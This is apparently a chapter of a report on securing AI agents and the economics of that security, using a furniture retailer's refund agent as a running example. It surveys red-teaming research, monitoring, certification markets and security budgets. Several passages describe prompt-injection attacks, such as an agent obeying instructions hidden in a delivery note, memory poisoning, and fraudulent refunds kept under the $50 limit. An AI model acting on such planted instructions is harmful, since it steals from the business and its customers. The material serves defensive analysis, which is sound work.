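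If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. But real attackers don't choose at random, and nobody knows how successful attacks are distributed among all possible messages. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that even repeated rounds of testing and retraining can't guarantee a model's safety. This is a good reason to put important limits in ordinary code. The refund tool compares a few numbers, so engineers can check what it does at $49.99, $50 and $50.01.

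### Monitoring and incident response

Once the agent is running, the retailer records each request to the refund tool with the customer, order, amount and result. It can set an alarm for patterns it predicted in its threat model, such as a sudden rise in refunds just below $50. Monitoring rarely prevents the first theft, but it can help the retailer stop a series of thefts within hours instead of months.

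Alarms are hard to set well because attacks are rare. Suppose the agent has 10,000 conversations a week, ten of which are attacks, and a detector catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2% of the honest conversations. Staff would receive about 209 alerts a week, about 200 of them false, and after a few weeks they may stop reading carefully. A less sensitive detector would waste less of their time but miss more attacks, including those that look like ordinary complaints.

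When an alarm turns out to be real, the retailer can switch off the refund tool and leave the agent answering questions. It then cancels the agent's credentials, saves the logs before anyone changes the system, and works out which customers the attack affected. If the agent stores earlier conversations, engineers also have to remove any planted text from its memory, or the attack may resume when they restart the agent.

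A rehearsal is worth the trouble because it might reveal that the warehouse software uses the same credentials, so cancelling them stops deliveries. But no plan can make a customer's leaked address private again, and the retailer may never recover the money.

### Repair and retest

Suppose a tester shows that a customer can claim every month that goods arrived damaged, get a refund and keep the goods. The engineers could change the system to pay refunds only after a courier has scanned the returned parcel. That prevents the original fraud, but honest customers now have to pack up broken glass and wait for their money. A tester should also check whether someone can get a refund by returning an empty box.

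Bullwinkel and colleagues call these rounds of attack and repair "break-fix cycles" and warn that a repair can introduce new risks. Testers therefore need to repeat the original attack, try variations of it, and check that the older safeguards still work. The retailer can add every successful attack to the automated tests it runs before each release, to catch later changes that undo the repair.

Securing an AI system is never finished. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on the economics of security and aim to make an attack cost more than it earns. By that standard, the retailer can tolerate a weakness that takes two days of effort to exploit and yields $50, but not one that yields the customer database, even if exploiting it takes months.

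### What organisations have in place

Zeltser and Yu's survey, published in September 2026 as the AI Security Decisions Report, gives some idea of how much of this work organisations do. The anonymous survey had ten questions and took about five minutes, according to SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026). Its questions follow the grid in Zeltser and Yu's *AI Defense Matrix*, which pairs each kind of AI asset with each of the six groups of outcomes in NIST's framework. Respondents said which assets they had, which of those assets had at least one dedicated control, where their controls came from and who decided.

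Most often, they protected AI with general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, controls they had built themselves, and finally products made specifically for AI security. Zeltser was surprised that AI security products came last, given how many are on sale, but the ranking fits the practices above. Fixing versions, restricting accounts and keeping logs all predate language models, and the refund limit is a few lines of the retailer's own code.

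General tools do leave a gap. A system that monitors logins would record the refund agent logging in correctly and issuing a refund it was allowed to issue, but it wouldn't detect that the agent was following an instruction in a delivery note. Respondents most often named the running text and the agent's identity as their biggest worries. These are two of the three assets least likely to have dedicated controls, so many security teams apparently know where they are exposed.

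Respondents worried least about AI-written code, which was also the asset they most often reported having. Fewer than half of the organisations with such code had a dedicated control for it. Zeltser suggests that respondents may trust their existing tools for checking code, or may not have thought about it much. Those tools won't help if a marketing employee builds a returns form with an AI assistant and puts it online without telling the engineers.

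HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), based on responses from more than 500 security professionals, reports similar findings. Encryption and governance were becoming common, while monitoring of running systems, adversarial testing and AI-specific incident response remained uneven. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers notice those gaps.

Zeltser and Yu also found a link between accountability and controls. About one in eight respondents said their organisation had not yet established who was accountable for AI security decisions. These respondents were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. The link does not show that making someone accountable would produce the controls, though Zeltser advises undecided organisations to start by appointing someone.

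The survey can't show that, because it asked everyone once and changed nothing. A company that has only just begun to use AI may not have got round to appointing an owner or adding controls. A larger security budget could pay for both. A company might also buy a control first and then need somebody to run it. And an employee who can't say who is in charge may not know which controls exist. One in eight of some 300 people is only about 40, so a few different answers would noticeably change the ratio. Zeltser's cautious reading is that many of the undecided organisations haven't yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI, in which case the missing owner and the missing controls may both result from that indecision.

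### When testing becomes a ritual

Engineering work can become a formality, as paperwork can. A team can copy the threat model from its last project, close alerts in batches, or hire testers and ignore what they find. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) collects accounts of how this happens from 17 people in or close to red teaming in China.

The researchers recruited participants through social and professional networks and asked them to suggest others. After using the first two interviews to improve their questions, they interviewed the other 15 people for an average of 46 minutes each. The group included red teamers inside technology companies, outside contractors, university researchers, engineers who did red teaming on the side and a product manager. More than half had less than a year of experience.

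Their work dealt more with harm to users, such as biased, false or pornographic output, than with intrusion. Ren and colleagues excluded two people who tested AI for textile factories because faulty textiles did not count as this kind of harm. The study is therefore better evidence of how organisations treat unwelcome test results than of how well they keep attackers out.

Its clearest finding is what Ren and colleagues call organisational resistance. Red teaming often began only after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before release, when fixing a serious flaw could mean expensive redesign and delay. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the team should let the "blue team", the defenders, win. Another contractor's team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay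 in the system's basic design, and the leaders angrily ordered the testers to stop.

Organisational inertia is less visible, because the testers keep working but find little. A researcher explained that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. A manager told another team not to reuse attacks already documented online, assuming that engineers would have fixed them. That assumption is a poor one, and retesting is done largely to check it.

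Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational mediocracy" for doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would not be the least compliant on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A chatbot could pass this kind of test and still give dangerous advice using words that are not on the list. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored a share of a similar list and did not discuss anything beyond it.

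Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and the lists of banned terms partly reflect Chinese regulation. But the pressure to judge a nearly finished product leniently could arise almost anywhere. If the furniture retailer has announced a Monday launch and testers empty the refund account on the Friday before, somebody will be tempted to dismiss the attack as unrealistic. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development, when changes are easier to make and testers are less likely to seem disruptive.

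### Is red teaming "security theater"?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) wrote that treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on security theater, which means measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises, including ones on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, along with 104 research papers and public comments to NIST.

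All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to decide against releasing the model. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether they had fixed the problems. Testers with little time tended to reuse attacks they knew would work. Feffer and colleagues feared that red teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company cites its testing as assurance without explaining what it found or fixed.

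Their criticism is narrower than the phrase suggests. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they wanted developers to keep doing it alongside other evaluations. They relied on public information and acknowledged that companies may do more in private. Releasing a model doesn't prove that a test had no effect, since developers may have fixed the worst problems first.

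Bullwinkel and colleagues cited this criticism a year later and offered Microsoft's experience as a partial reply. By October 2024, their team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. They agreed that much about red teaming remained unsettled, but described a definite method: choose realistic harms, attack the complete system, use human judgement where automated scoring fails, and repeat after repairs. This answers the complaint about unclear structure better than the one about follow-up, because the red team only identifies risks and leaves the repairs to product teams. Of the paper's five case studies, which Microsoft's own staff chose, only the one on FFmpeg describes a completed repair.

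People disagree partly because they use one name for different activities. Feffer and colleagues classed 69 of the 104 papers as dealing only with risks whose definition is disputed, such as hate speech, and 19 as dealing only with clearer failures, such as leaks of private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can usually reproduce a traditional security flaw and judge its severity, while assessing harmful content is more subjective. If a tester moves $400 out of the refund account, the result is hard to dispute. The charge of theater is therefore weaker against this kind of test, as long as somebody has to act on the result.

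Other critics object to what testers focus on. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on flaws in models and neglect many of the lessons of cybersecurity. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate collections of test prompts, and concluded that they tend to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular users when they think about risk. A collection bought by the furniture retailer would have this problem, because none of its prompts would mention delivery notes or take the $50 limit into account.

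Scores from such collections also need careful interpretation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions comparisons of attack success rates and cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests. If the refund agent resisted 90% of attacks last month and 95% this month, it may have improved, or the testers may have used easier prompts.

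*AI Security Priorities* (2026), which addresses companies that develop the most valuable models, warns that red teaming can give a false sense of security because organisations often give testers too few resources, forbid certain attacks or have no way to enforce repairs. It proposes detailed specifications for tests against the most capable attackers, including states. A furniture retailer doesn't need such specifications, but it could use some of the questions that Feffer and colleagues suggest for any red-teaming exercise. The retailer would decide which results would stop the release and name the engineer who must fix the problems found. It could also let an executive outside the product team decide whether the agent launches on Monday.

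## Whether security wins customers

If better security brought in more customers, the retailer that wants to sell its refund agent to other shops might pay for independent testers even though no law or contract demands it. This argument for security as a market differentiator has four premises:

- Buyers care whether an AI system is secure.
- They can tell secure suppliers from insecure ones.
- They reward secure suppliers by choosing them more often or paying them more.
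- The reward exceeds the cost of the extra security.

The argument depends on all four conditions. If one fails, a supplier may still have good reasons to spend money on security, such as avoiding its own losses from theft, but it can't count on customers to cover the cost.

### Whether buyers care

Many British buyers of AI had given its security little thought in early 2024. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) interviewed 350 businesses by telephone that January and February, all of which used AI or planned to. Of the 239 already using it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, 40% had some and 13% were unsure. Firms that had or planned such practices were often vague about them. Of these 150 firms, 29% could not say what the practices were, and 27% mentioned "firewalls for AI".

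Interviewers also asked all 350 firms what they expected from AI suppliers. Of these firms, 39% expected no particular security features and 33% were unsure. The most common expectation among the rest was data protection and privacy, which 11% of all respondents named. Only 2% named protection against hacking.

According to DSIT's technical report on the survey, interviewers asked whether respondents expected specific security features in AI companies' models and systems, and anyone who said yes had to name them without a list to choose from. A manager who assumed that a large supplier would take care of security could reasonably have said no, so these answers don't show that 39% of buyers were indifferent. Still, a buyer with no requirement in mind is unlikely to compare suppliers on security.

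The survey has other limits. IFF called 10,924 businesses to get its 350 interviews, deliberately over-represented medium and large firms, and did not weight the results to correct for this. The survey is also nearly three years old. ChatGPT was the most common product among the AI users, and the interviewers' list of technologies did not include agents.

For its July 2026 survey, DSIT asked 50 firms that sell AI security services to rate their clients' interest over the previous six to twelve months on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.2 for secure development (41 answers), 6.9 for secure design (47 answers), and 6.2 for deployment, maintenance and end of life combined (37 answers). Providers who gave a score of 8 or more most often said that clients wanted protection, especially from data breaches. They cited regulation and contracts less often. Those who gave 5 or less said that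 AI security was not a priority for their clients, that clients underestimated the risk, or that clients thought their existing measures were enough.

DSIT advises caution with these explanations because so few firms gave them. It also acknowledges that providers may have wanted to look good in research for a government client. Providers also have a commercial interest in the answer, and they mostly hear from companies already looking to buy security.

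Even if the providers are right, they were describing clients who buy security testing, not clients who are choosing an AI system. A bank that hires testers to attack its own chatbot cares about security, but it may have chosen the chatbot's supplier on price. The two surveys also don't show a trend, because one recorded buyers' own expectations and the other recorded sellers' accounts of their clients.

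### Telling secure suppliers from insecure ones

A shop comparing two refund agents can see their chat windows, features and prices, but not that one agent's refund tool accepts any order number. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what can happen when sellers know more about quality than buyers do, using the example of used cars, some of which are bad ones, or "lemons".

Suppose a secure agent is worth $12,000 a year to a shop, and an insecure one is worth $4,000 after the losses it will probably cause. If half the agents on sale are secure and shops can't tell which, a shop would pay about $8,000 for either kind. A secure supplier with costs of $9,000 would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market or cuts its security spending. Shops eventually notice that most of the remaining agents are insecure, and their offers fall towards $4,000.

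Akerlof's own example is more extreme. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is at most *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at no more than 3*p*/4, which is less than the price. So nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

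The market for AI products has not collapsed like this. Shops buy an agent for many reasons besides security, and a manager who never thinks about attacks won't offer less because of them. The insecure supplier then gets the full price, while the secure one has higher costs and can't charge more. Unlike Akerlof's car owners, AI suppliers also may not know the quality of what they sell. A supplier that has never tested its own agent by attacking it may know little more about its security than the customer does.

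Sellers can try to prove their quality with a signal, such as a certificate. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when this works, using job applicants as the sellers and education as the signal. The signal must be easier for better applicants to acquire than for worse ones. Otherwise everyone has the same reason to acquire it, and employers can't use it to tell better applicants from worse ones.

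In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A given amount of education, *y*, costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is above 1, the less productive workers don't try to meet it, because the raise wouldn't cover their cost. The more productive ones still meet it as long as it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, but a requirement of 1.9 costs each of the more productive workers 0.95, compared with 0.55 for a requirement of 1.1, and gives employers no extra information. Buyers who lengthen their security questionnaires from 75 questions to 300 may likewise be raising vendors' costs without learning more about their security.

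The condition applies to security certificates. Suppose a certificate brings any firm that holds it an extra $100,000 in sales. For simplicity, the example leaves out the cost of serving those customers.

| | Secure firm | Insecure firm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the certificate at first | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| Gain or loss | $60,000 gain | $30,000 loss |
| Cost after automation | $40,000 | $60,000 |
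| Gain | $60,000 | $40,000 |

At first only the secure firm buys the certificate, so customers can use it to find a secure supplier. After automation cuts the insecure firm's cost of certification to $60,000, both firms buy it, and customers again cannot tell which one is secure. The firms now spend $100,000 between them, and neither can easily stop because customers may take a missing certificate as a bad sign.

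But the effect on customers depends on which part of the insecure firm's cost fell. Its original $130,000 might consist of $40,000 for the audit and $90,000 for repairs to its system. If new software makes the repairs cheaper, both firms end up certified and secure, which is good for customers even though they can no longer use the certificate to choose between suppliers. If the software only makes it easier to produce acceptable documents about an unrepaired system, customers can no longer use the certificate to tell which firm is secure, and they may buy from the one that isn't.

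A guarantee, one of the remedies Akerlof lists, could meet Spence's condition without an auditor. A supplier might promise to repay shops for any refund that an attacker obtains through its agent. If attackers would take $2,000 a year per shop through a secure agent and $30,000 through an insecure one, only a secure supplier can afford to promise this. However, a small supplier might go bankrupt after a large theft. A shop might also struggle to prove that an attack caused a particular loss, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary complaint.

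### A test with online trust seals

No study appears to have checked whether certified AI suppliers are more secure than uncertified ones, but an older study tested a similar question on websites. In the 2000s, many sites displayed seals from organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine to reassure visitors about privacy and safety. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that held these seals with sites that didn't.

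Edelman needed to know how sites behaved, which visitors could not easily see. He served on the advisory board of a company called SiteAdvisor, which had automated tests for this. Its software gave each web form a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and looked for spyware. Edelman applied the results to about half a million popular sites.

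Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail the tests.

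TRUSTe's main check was to ask sites about their own practices, so an untrustworthy site could get a seal fairly easily, and it had more to gain than a trustworthy one from looking safe. BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring a satisfactory record of handling complaints and examining applicants in more detail. Three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy. But a random group of 287 uncertified sites would contain three or fewer untrustworthy ones roughly 7% of the time, so the low rate could be luck. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

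Edelman thought that seals could lose their value gradually. If the first holders are reputable and visitors are slow to learn, later holders benefit from a reputation they did not earn. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it certified in January 2006. Edelman had no records of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged the early holders by their later conduct.

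TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that its standards were strict, that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. All of this could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a certifier can turn away 12% of a poor group of applicants and still certify sites that are worse than average. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, such as sending large amounts of email, so a site could follow every rule and still fail the tests. Edelman replied in effect that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Customers can likewise read too much into a SOC 2 report that leaves out the system they are buying.

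The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2015), later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 as part of a settlement. The allegation covers a later period than most of Edelman's data, so it doesn't confirm his figures, but it suggests that the checks behind the seal were weaker than TRUSTe had led people to believe.

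Edelman also cites research showing that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers. Buyers may therefore reward a signal whether or not it reflects quality. A supplier could profit from its certificate and wrongly conclude that customers are rewarding its security.

Websites in 2006 are only loosely comparable to AI suppliers today. Their visitors were consumers who glanced at a logo, whereas a company that buys an AI agent can read the audit report, question the supplier and write requirements into the contract. But the company still can't see most of what the supplier does, and it still relies on a certifier the supplier pays.

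### What better information can do

Buyers can make good use of incomplete information if it is accurate. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which people made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could hand each one to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Each person did ten rounds of three kinds of task. Some participants had no information about the systems, some saw each system's accuracy, and one group also saw a score for the quality of each system's data.

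People who saw only the accuracy score avoided poor systems much more often than people who saw nothing, and they made better decisions. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, although it shrank when most systems were poor. Participants who saw both scores had complete information and avoided the poor systems, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. They did around 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision.

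Erlei and colleagues tested accuracy and data quality. Security is harder to score, because attackers can keep changing their wording until something works. The amount of money independent testers took from the agent, reported with the number of attempts and the conditions, might be a more useful disclosure than a success rate.

Information can also go out of date without any change to the product. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives the example of an internet camera that fully complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and runs the same software throughout. As AI agents get better at attacking it, the camera goes from secure to exploitable while its safety mark remains valid. According to the paper, a mark that no longer reflects security is worse than none, because the manufacturer has met its obligation and the risk passes to buyers who can't see it.

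That conclusion depends on what buyers would have done without the mark. A cautious company might have tested the camera or kept it off its main network, so the mark harms that company. A household that would have bought the cheapest camera anyway loses less. The mark may still have kept the worst products out of the shops, even if it no longer shows that the remaining ones are safe.

### Being allowed to bid

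A security certificate often only makes a company eligible to compete for a contract, so a company that wins after producing one did not necessarily win because of its security.

*A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes how a large company in a regulated industry can vet suppliers of rented online software. Before anyone signs a contract, a risk team rates how risky the purchase could be, sends the supplier a questionnaire on security, privacy, insurance and financial health, and reviews its SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate along with a summary of its security tests. The team then decides whether the supplier's security programme meets the company's threshold for acceptable risk. A supplier well above the threshold may get a better rating than one that just reaches it, but both can sign.

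Suppose a chain of furniture shops invites four suppliers to offer a refund agent and requires a SOC 2 report. One supplier has no report and drops out. Two have the report and charge $10,000 a year. The fourth, our retailer, has the report and has also paid independent testers to attack its refund tool, and it charges $11,500. If the chain compares only features and price, the SOC 2 report keeps the retailer in contention, but the testing loses it the sale by raising its price. Security is a differentiator only if the chain counts the testing in the retailer's favour when choosing among the remaining three.

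The most detailed evidence comes from ordinary software. For *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people from 15 small and medium-sized Danish companies that develop software for other businesses. One company had a customer who wanted to buy its product but was not allowed to, because the customer's data protection officer insisted on a SOC 2 report or something similar, which the company did not have.

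Large clients often sent questionnaires of 75 to 300 questions. One supplier took these seriously and asked customers to explain the questions it didn't understand. Several times the customers admitted they didn't know what they were asking. Another supplier found that clients stopped worrying once they saw that the accounting firm PwC had produced its audit report. These buyers wanted evidence that somebody had checked but showed little interest in the findings. A supplier with unusually good answers would gain little from such customers.

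A few participants described security as closer to a competitive advantage. One felt that detailed answers to a questionnaire had improved its standing against competitors. Another had invested early to satisfy the customers with the strictest requirements, and found that this satisfied the others too. Small clients often asked for little or nothing. One participant said these clients were content if the supplier used Microsoft's products and followed Microsoft's guidance.

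Asadi and colleagues interviewed the 15 companies between November 2023 and January 2024, none of them as an AI supplier. They heard only from the sellers, so the customers may have had reasons they didn't share. But the pattern fits the Secureframe survey in which companies reported losing revenue because they lacked verifiable credentials. That survey is evidence that customers exclude suppliers without credentials, but it doesn't show whether they prefer the most secure of the rest.

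Many AI suppliers advertise their certificates on a "trust" page on their websites. This can save a buyer time, but once every serious competitor has the same certificates, the page no longer gives buyers a reason to choose one supplier over another. A supplier that wants to stand out would have to publish something its rivals can't easily match. One of the Danish suppliers said it could not even use its audit in marketing, and others had similar reports that clients could download only after logging in.

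Demand for certificates can also spread from one company to the next. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), a paper on the EU's NIS2 law for important sectors, lists good practices that include getting suppliers' assurance that they have not knowingly included hidden features or backdoors, and passing security requirements along the supply chain. A bank might therefore impose requirements on a software company, which imposes them on the retailer, although neither the software company nor the retailer's other customers would have asked for them. A small client whose own customers wanted a certificate asked one of the Danish suppliers for one. The supplier refused unless the client paid for it, because the client's business was too small to justify the cost.

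### Whether the reward covers the cost

In DSIT's 2026 survey, providers estimated what an average customer paid each year for each of their most popular services. Of 236 AI security services from 48 providers, 35% were free and 37% cost £50,000 or more. Ordinary software security services were usually cheaper, with 39% costing under £5,000 and only 7% costing £50,000 or more.

DSIT infers from the wide range of prices that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations, but this may be too optimistic. The percentages count services, and a free service may do an entirely different job from a £50,000 one, so a small firm that needs the expensive one gets no help from the free one. A few providers said their services were still experimental, so some of the free ones may not stay free. The Danish suppliers, who were buyers, named price as one of the main obstacles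 to certification.

If the retailer spends $60,000 a year on a certificate and independent tests, and makes a profit of $6,000 a year on each shop that uses its agent, it breaks even only if the spending wins ten shops that would not otherwise have bought the agent. A supplier with a few large customers might recover the money from a single contract, while one with many small customers who never ask about security might not recover it at all.

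A certificate can also save work. The Danish participants found questionnaires repetitive and generally preferred certification. If a questionnaire takes 30 hours of staff time at $80 an hour, it costs $2,400, so a certificate that costs $40,000 a year would pay for itself by replacing 17 questionnaires a year, but some customers want both. Certification is also hard to drop. One participant had followed ISO/IEC 27001 without getting certified, partly because customers would think less of a company that lost its certificate than of one that never had one.

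These savings and the access to customers come from holding the certificate. The retailer's $50 monthly limit on refunds brings no such benefit unless a customer asks about it, though it may do more to stop thieves. But if the retailer repays shops for fraudulent refunds, the limit reduces its own losses, so it may be worth having even if it brings no extra sales.

### Insurers and procurement rules

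DSIT also asked the AI security providers what non-financial support would encourage them to offer more services. Of the 47 who answered, about 70% wanted substantially more demand from clients and 51% wanted legislative measures. The first answer is close to circular, since most businesses would sell more if more people wanted to buy. Yet the same providers reported high client interest, and fewer of them would be asking for more demand if that interest were already leading to plenty of purchases.

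Individual providers had more specific suggestions. One was for buyers to require compliance with the UK's AI security code in procurement, as some already do with ISO standards. This would create demand quickly, but the code would become another condition for bidding, and suppliers would have no new reason to do more than it requires.

Another suggestion was that cyber insurers demand certain security measures. A provider in the parallel survey of software security firms suggested linking insurance costs to penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system. Both are proposals, so they are weak evidence of what insurers require now. In DSIT's 2024 survey, only 2% of firms that had or planned AI-specific practices mentioned cyber insurance when describing them.

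Insurers have a reason to find out how secure a customer is. In Akerlof's example of health insurance for older people, the healthiest stop buying as the price rises, which leaves the insurer with those most likely to claim. An insurer that charged every company with a refund agent the same premium would similarly attract the companies with the least secure agents. The insurer also loses money when it approves an insecure company, unlike a certifier, which collects a fee from the company it approves.

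An insurer could reward security above the minimum, which a pass-or-fail procurement rule does not. If it expected attackers to take $50,000 a year through one company's agent and $20,000 through another's, it could charge the second company about $30,000 less. The retailer's refund limit would then lower its premium even if no customer asked about it. But the insurer would need to know how much such a limit reduces losses, and agents that can issue refunds are probably too new to have produced many claims. Until it has more claims to learn from, it may rely on the same certificates and questionnaires as everyone else.

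## How much is spent on securing AI, and on what grounds

Like insurers, companies have few past losses to learn from when they decide how much to spend on protecting an AI agent. Surveys of security budgets give a rough idea of what they spend, but most combine spending on protecting AI with spending on AI tools that defend other systems. The defensive tools seem to account for most of the total.

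### What the budget surveys count

The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search published their annual survey of security budgets in September 2026. Hinton's *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (2026) describes it in detail. The charts in BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) come from a survey that the consulting firm ran in March with GLG, which connects clients with experts. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers retail and hospitality companies, which share information about cyber threats through RH-ISAC. The market research firm ETR (2026) surveyed security leaders, some of them at the largest US companies.

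| Survey | Who answered | Finding on AI | What the AI money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | More than 500 US security executives | 69% chose AI as a priority for new money | Apparently AI tools for defence |
| BCG and GLG | 302 security leaders worldwide | AI and compliance are driving growth in spending | Both, with no separate category for protecting AI |
| RH-ISAC | 201 CISOs | Nearly 90% expect AI-related security spending to rise | Apparently AI tools for defence |
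| ETR | 517 security leaders | Protecting language models and generative AI is the top budget priority | Protecting AI |

Hinton explains that the CISOs could choose several priorities and that AI, at 69%, attracted the most votes, though some news reports described it as their main or top priority. The other results fit Hinton's explanation, as 51% chose automating security operations and 39% chose better identity management, according to Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, describes the 69% answer as "AI for security". Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, names automation and identity management as two areas where the AI money goes. Most of this money is probably not for protecting AI systems, because a tool that sorts security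 alerts, for example, helps to defend the whole company. Identity management could serve either purpose, because AI agents need accounts too.

AI still takes a small share of the average budget, at 3% according to IANS, which gave it a separate line for the first time this year. Jones reports that budgets range from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. At 3%, the smaller companies would spend about $30,000 on AI and the largest more than $900,000. The smaller sum would not cover the $60,000 that the retailer would spend on a certificate and independent tests, even if none of it went on defensive tools.

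The 3% probably understates what companies spend, because only 24% of organisations track AI separately within the security budget. Another 38% mix it with other security spending, and the remaining 38% pay for it from IT, data or innovation budgets. About 70% of organisations with a separate budget line reported an increase in AI funding, compared with 42% of those that mixed it in and 31% of those that funded it elsewhere. A separate line may help a CISO argue for money, but a company might also create one because its AI spending has grown. A CISO may also not know what the IT department has bought.

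Many organisations can spend more on securing AI only by spending less on something else, because their security budgets are not growing. *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025) gives average budget growth of 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. Mean growth in 2026 was 5%, but the median was zero, as 45% of organisations kept their budgets flat and 10% cut them. Companies backed by venture capital, whose budgets grew by 14% on average, raised the mean.

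Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that CISOs in retail and hospitality expected spending increases to come often from reallocating existing money. Channel Dive dates the survey to late 2025, so these were forecasts for a year that is now almost over.

RH-ISAC's figures for total spending call for some caution. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* describes budgets growing in small steps, yet average security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, an increase of almost a third. The figures also conflict with each other. Companies spent 3.9% of revenue on IT, which would make security about 19% of the IT budget, but the survey puts it at 5.8%. Averages can diverge like this if a few companies have unusual figures or if different people answer each question, and either would make the rise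 less reliable.

BCG found that its respondents' spending grew by 12% in 2025, against an expected 7%, while IANS found growth of 4% for the same year. BCG surveyed companies worldwide, and IANS's sample includes government bodies and nonprofits, whose 2026 budgets grew by only 1% on average. These differences may not explain the whole gap. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* and IANS both found average growth of 5% in 2026.

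BCG distinguishes "security for AI" from "AI for security", but when it asked companies where they expected to spend more, none of the more than 20 product categories it offered was for protecting AI. Cloud and container security came first, with 69% expecting an increase. ETR reported in the same month that protecting language models and generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the top budget priority. The two results are compatible because BCG's respondents could not choose AI protection. Some of them may have counted protecting a cloud-based chatbot as cloud security.

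Far fewer people answered BCG's questions about specific AI controls. Only 70 said which controls they used. About 29 of them had formal AI governance processes and about 16 monitored their agents. The finding that organisations with more controls suffered less harm comes from comparing 18 people with 26.

Funding specifically for protecting AI may have been slow to arrive. Gary Brickhouse, CISO of the security firm GuidePoint, told Alspach (2026) in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* that he expected increases to start in 2027, once executives have a clearer idea of how their businesses will use AI. He said many security teams are currently paying to prevent only the most catastrophic outcomes. In ISG's survey, 58% called their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks, although those risks could include attackers using AI against ordinary systems. The Information's *AI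 Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that large companies plan to spend significantly more on monitoring how employees use AI and on AI models that find vulnerabilities; only the monitoring has much to do with securing the companies' own AI.

Vendor polls can add a little evidence. *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a poll by DNSFilter, which sells web filtering, in which 40.3% of respondents said their next security dollar would go to AI security and governance. The article does not give the number of respondents, and "governance" might mean a monitoring system or a policy document. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of 750 IT decision-makers commissioned by Exabeam, a security software company. They named AI as the top reason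 for budget increases and also as the first thing they would cut. If the cuts included monitoring, a company's AI agent could keep issuing refunds with nobody reading its alerts.

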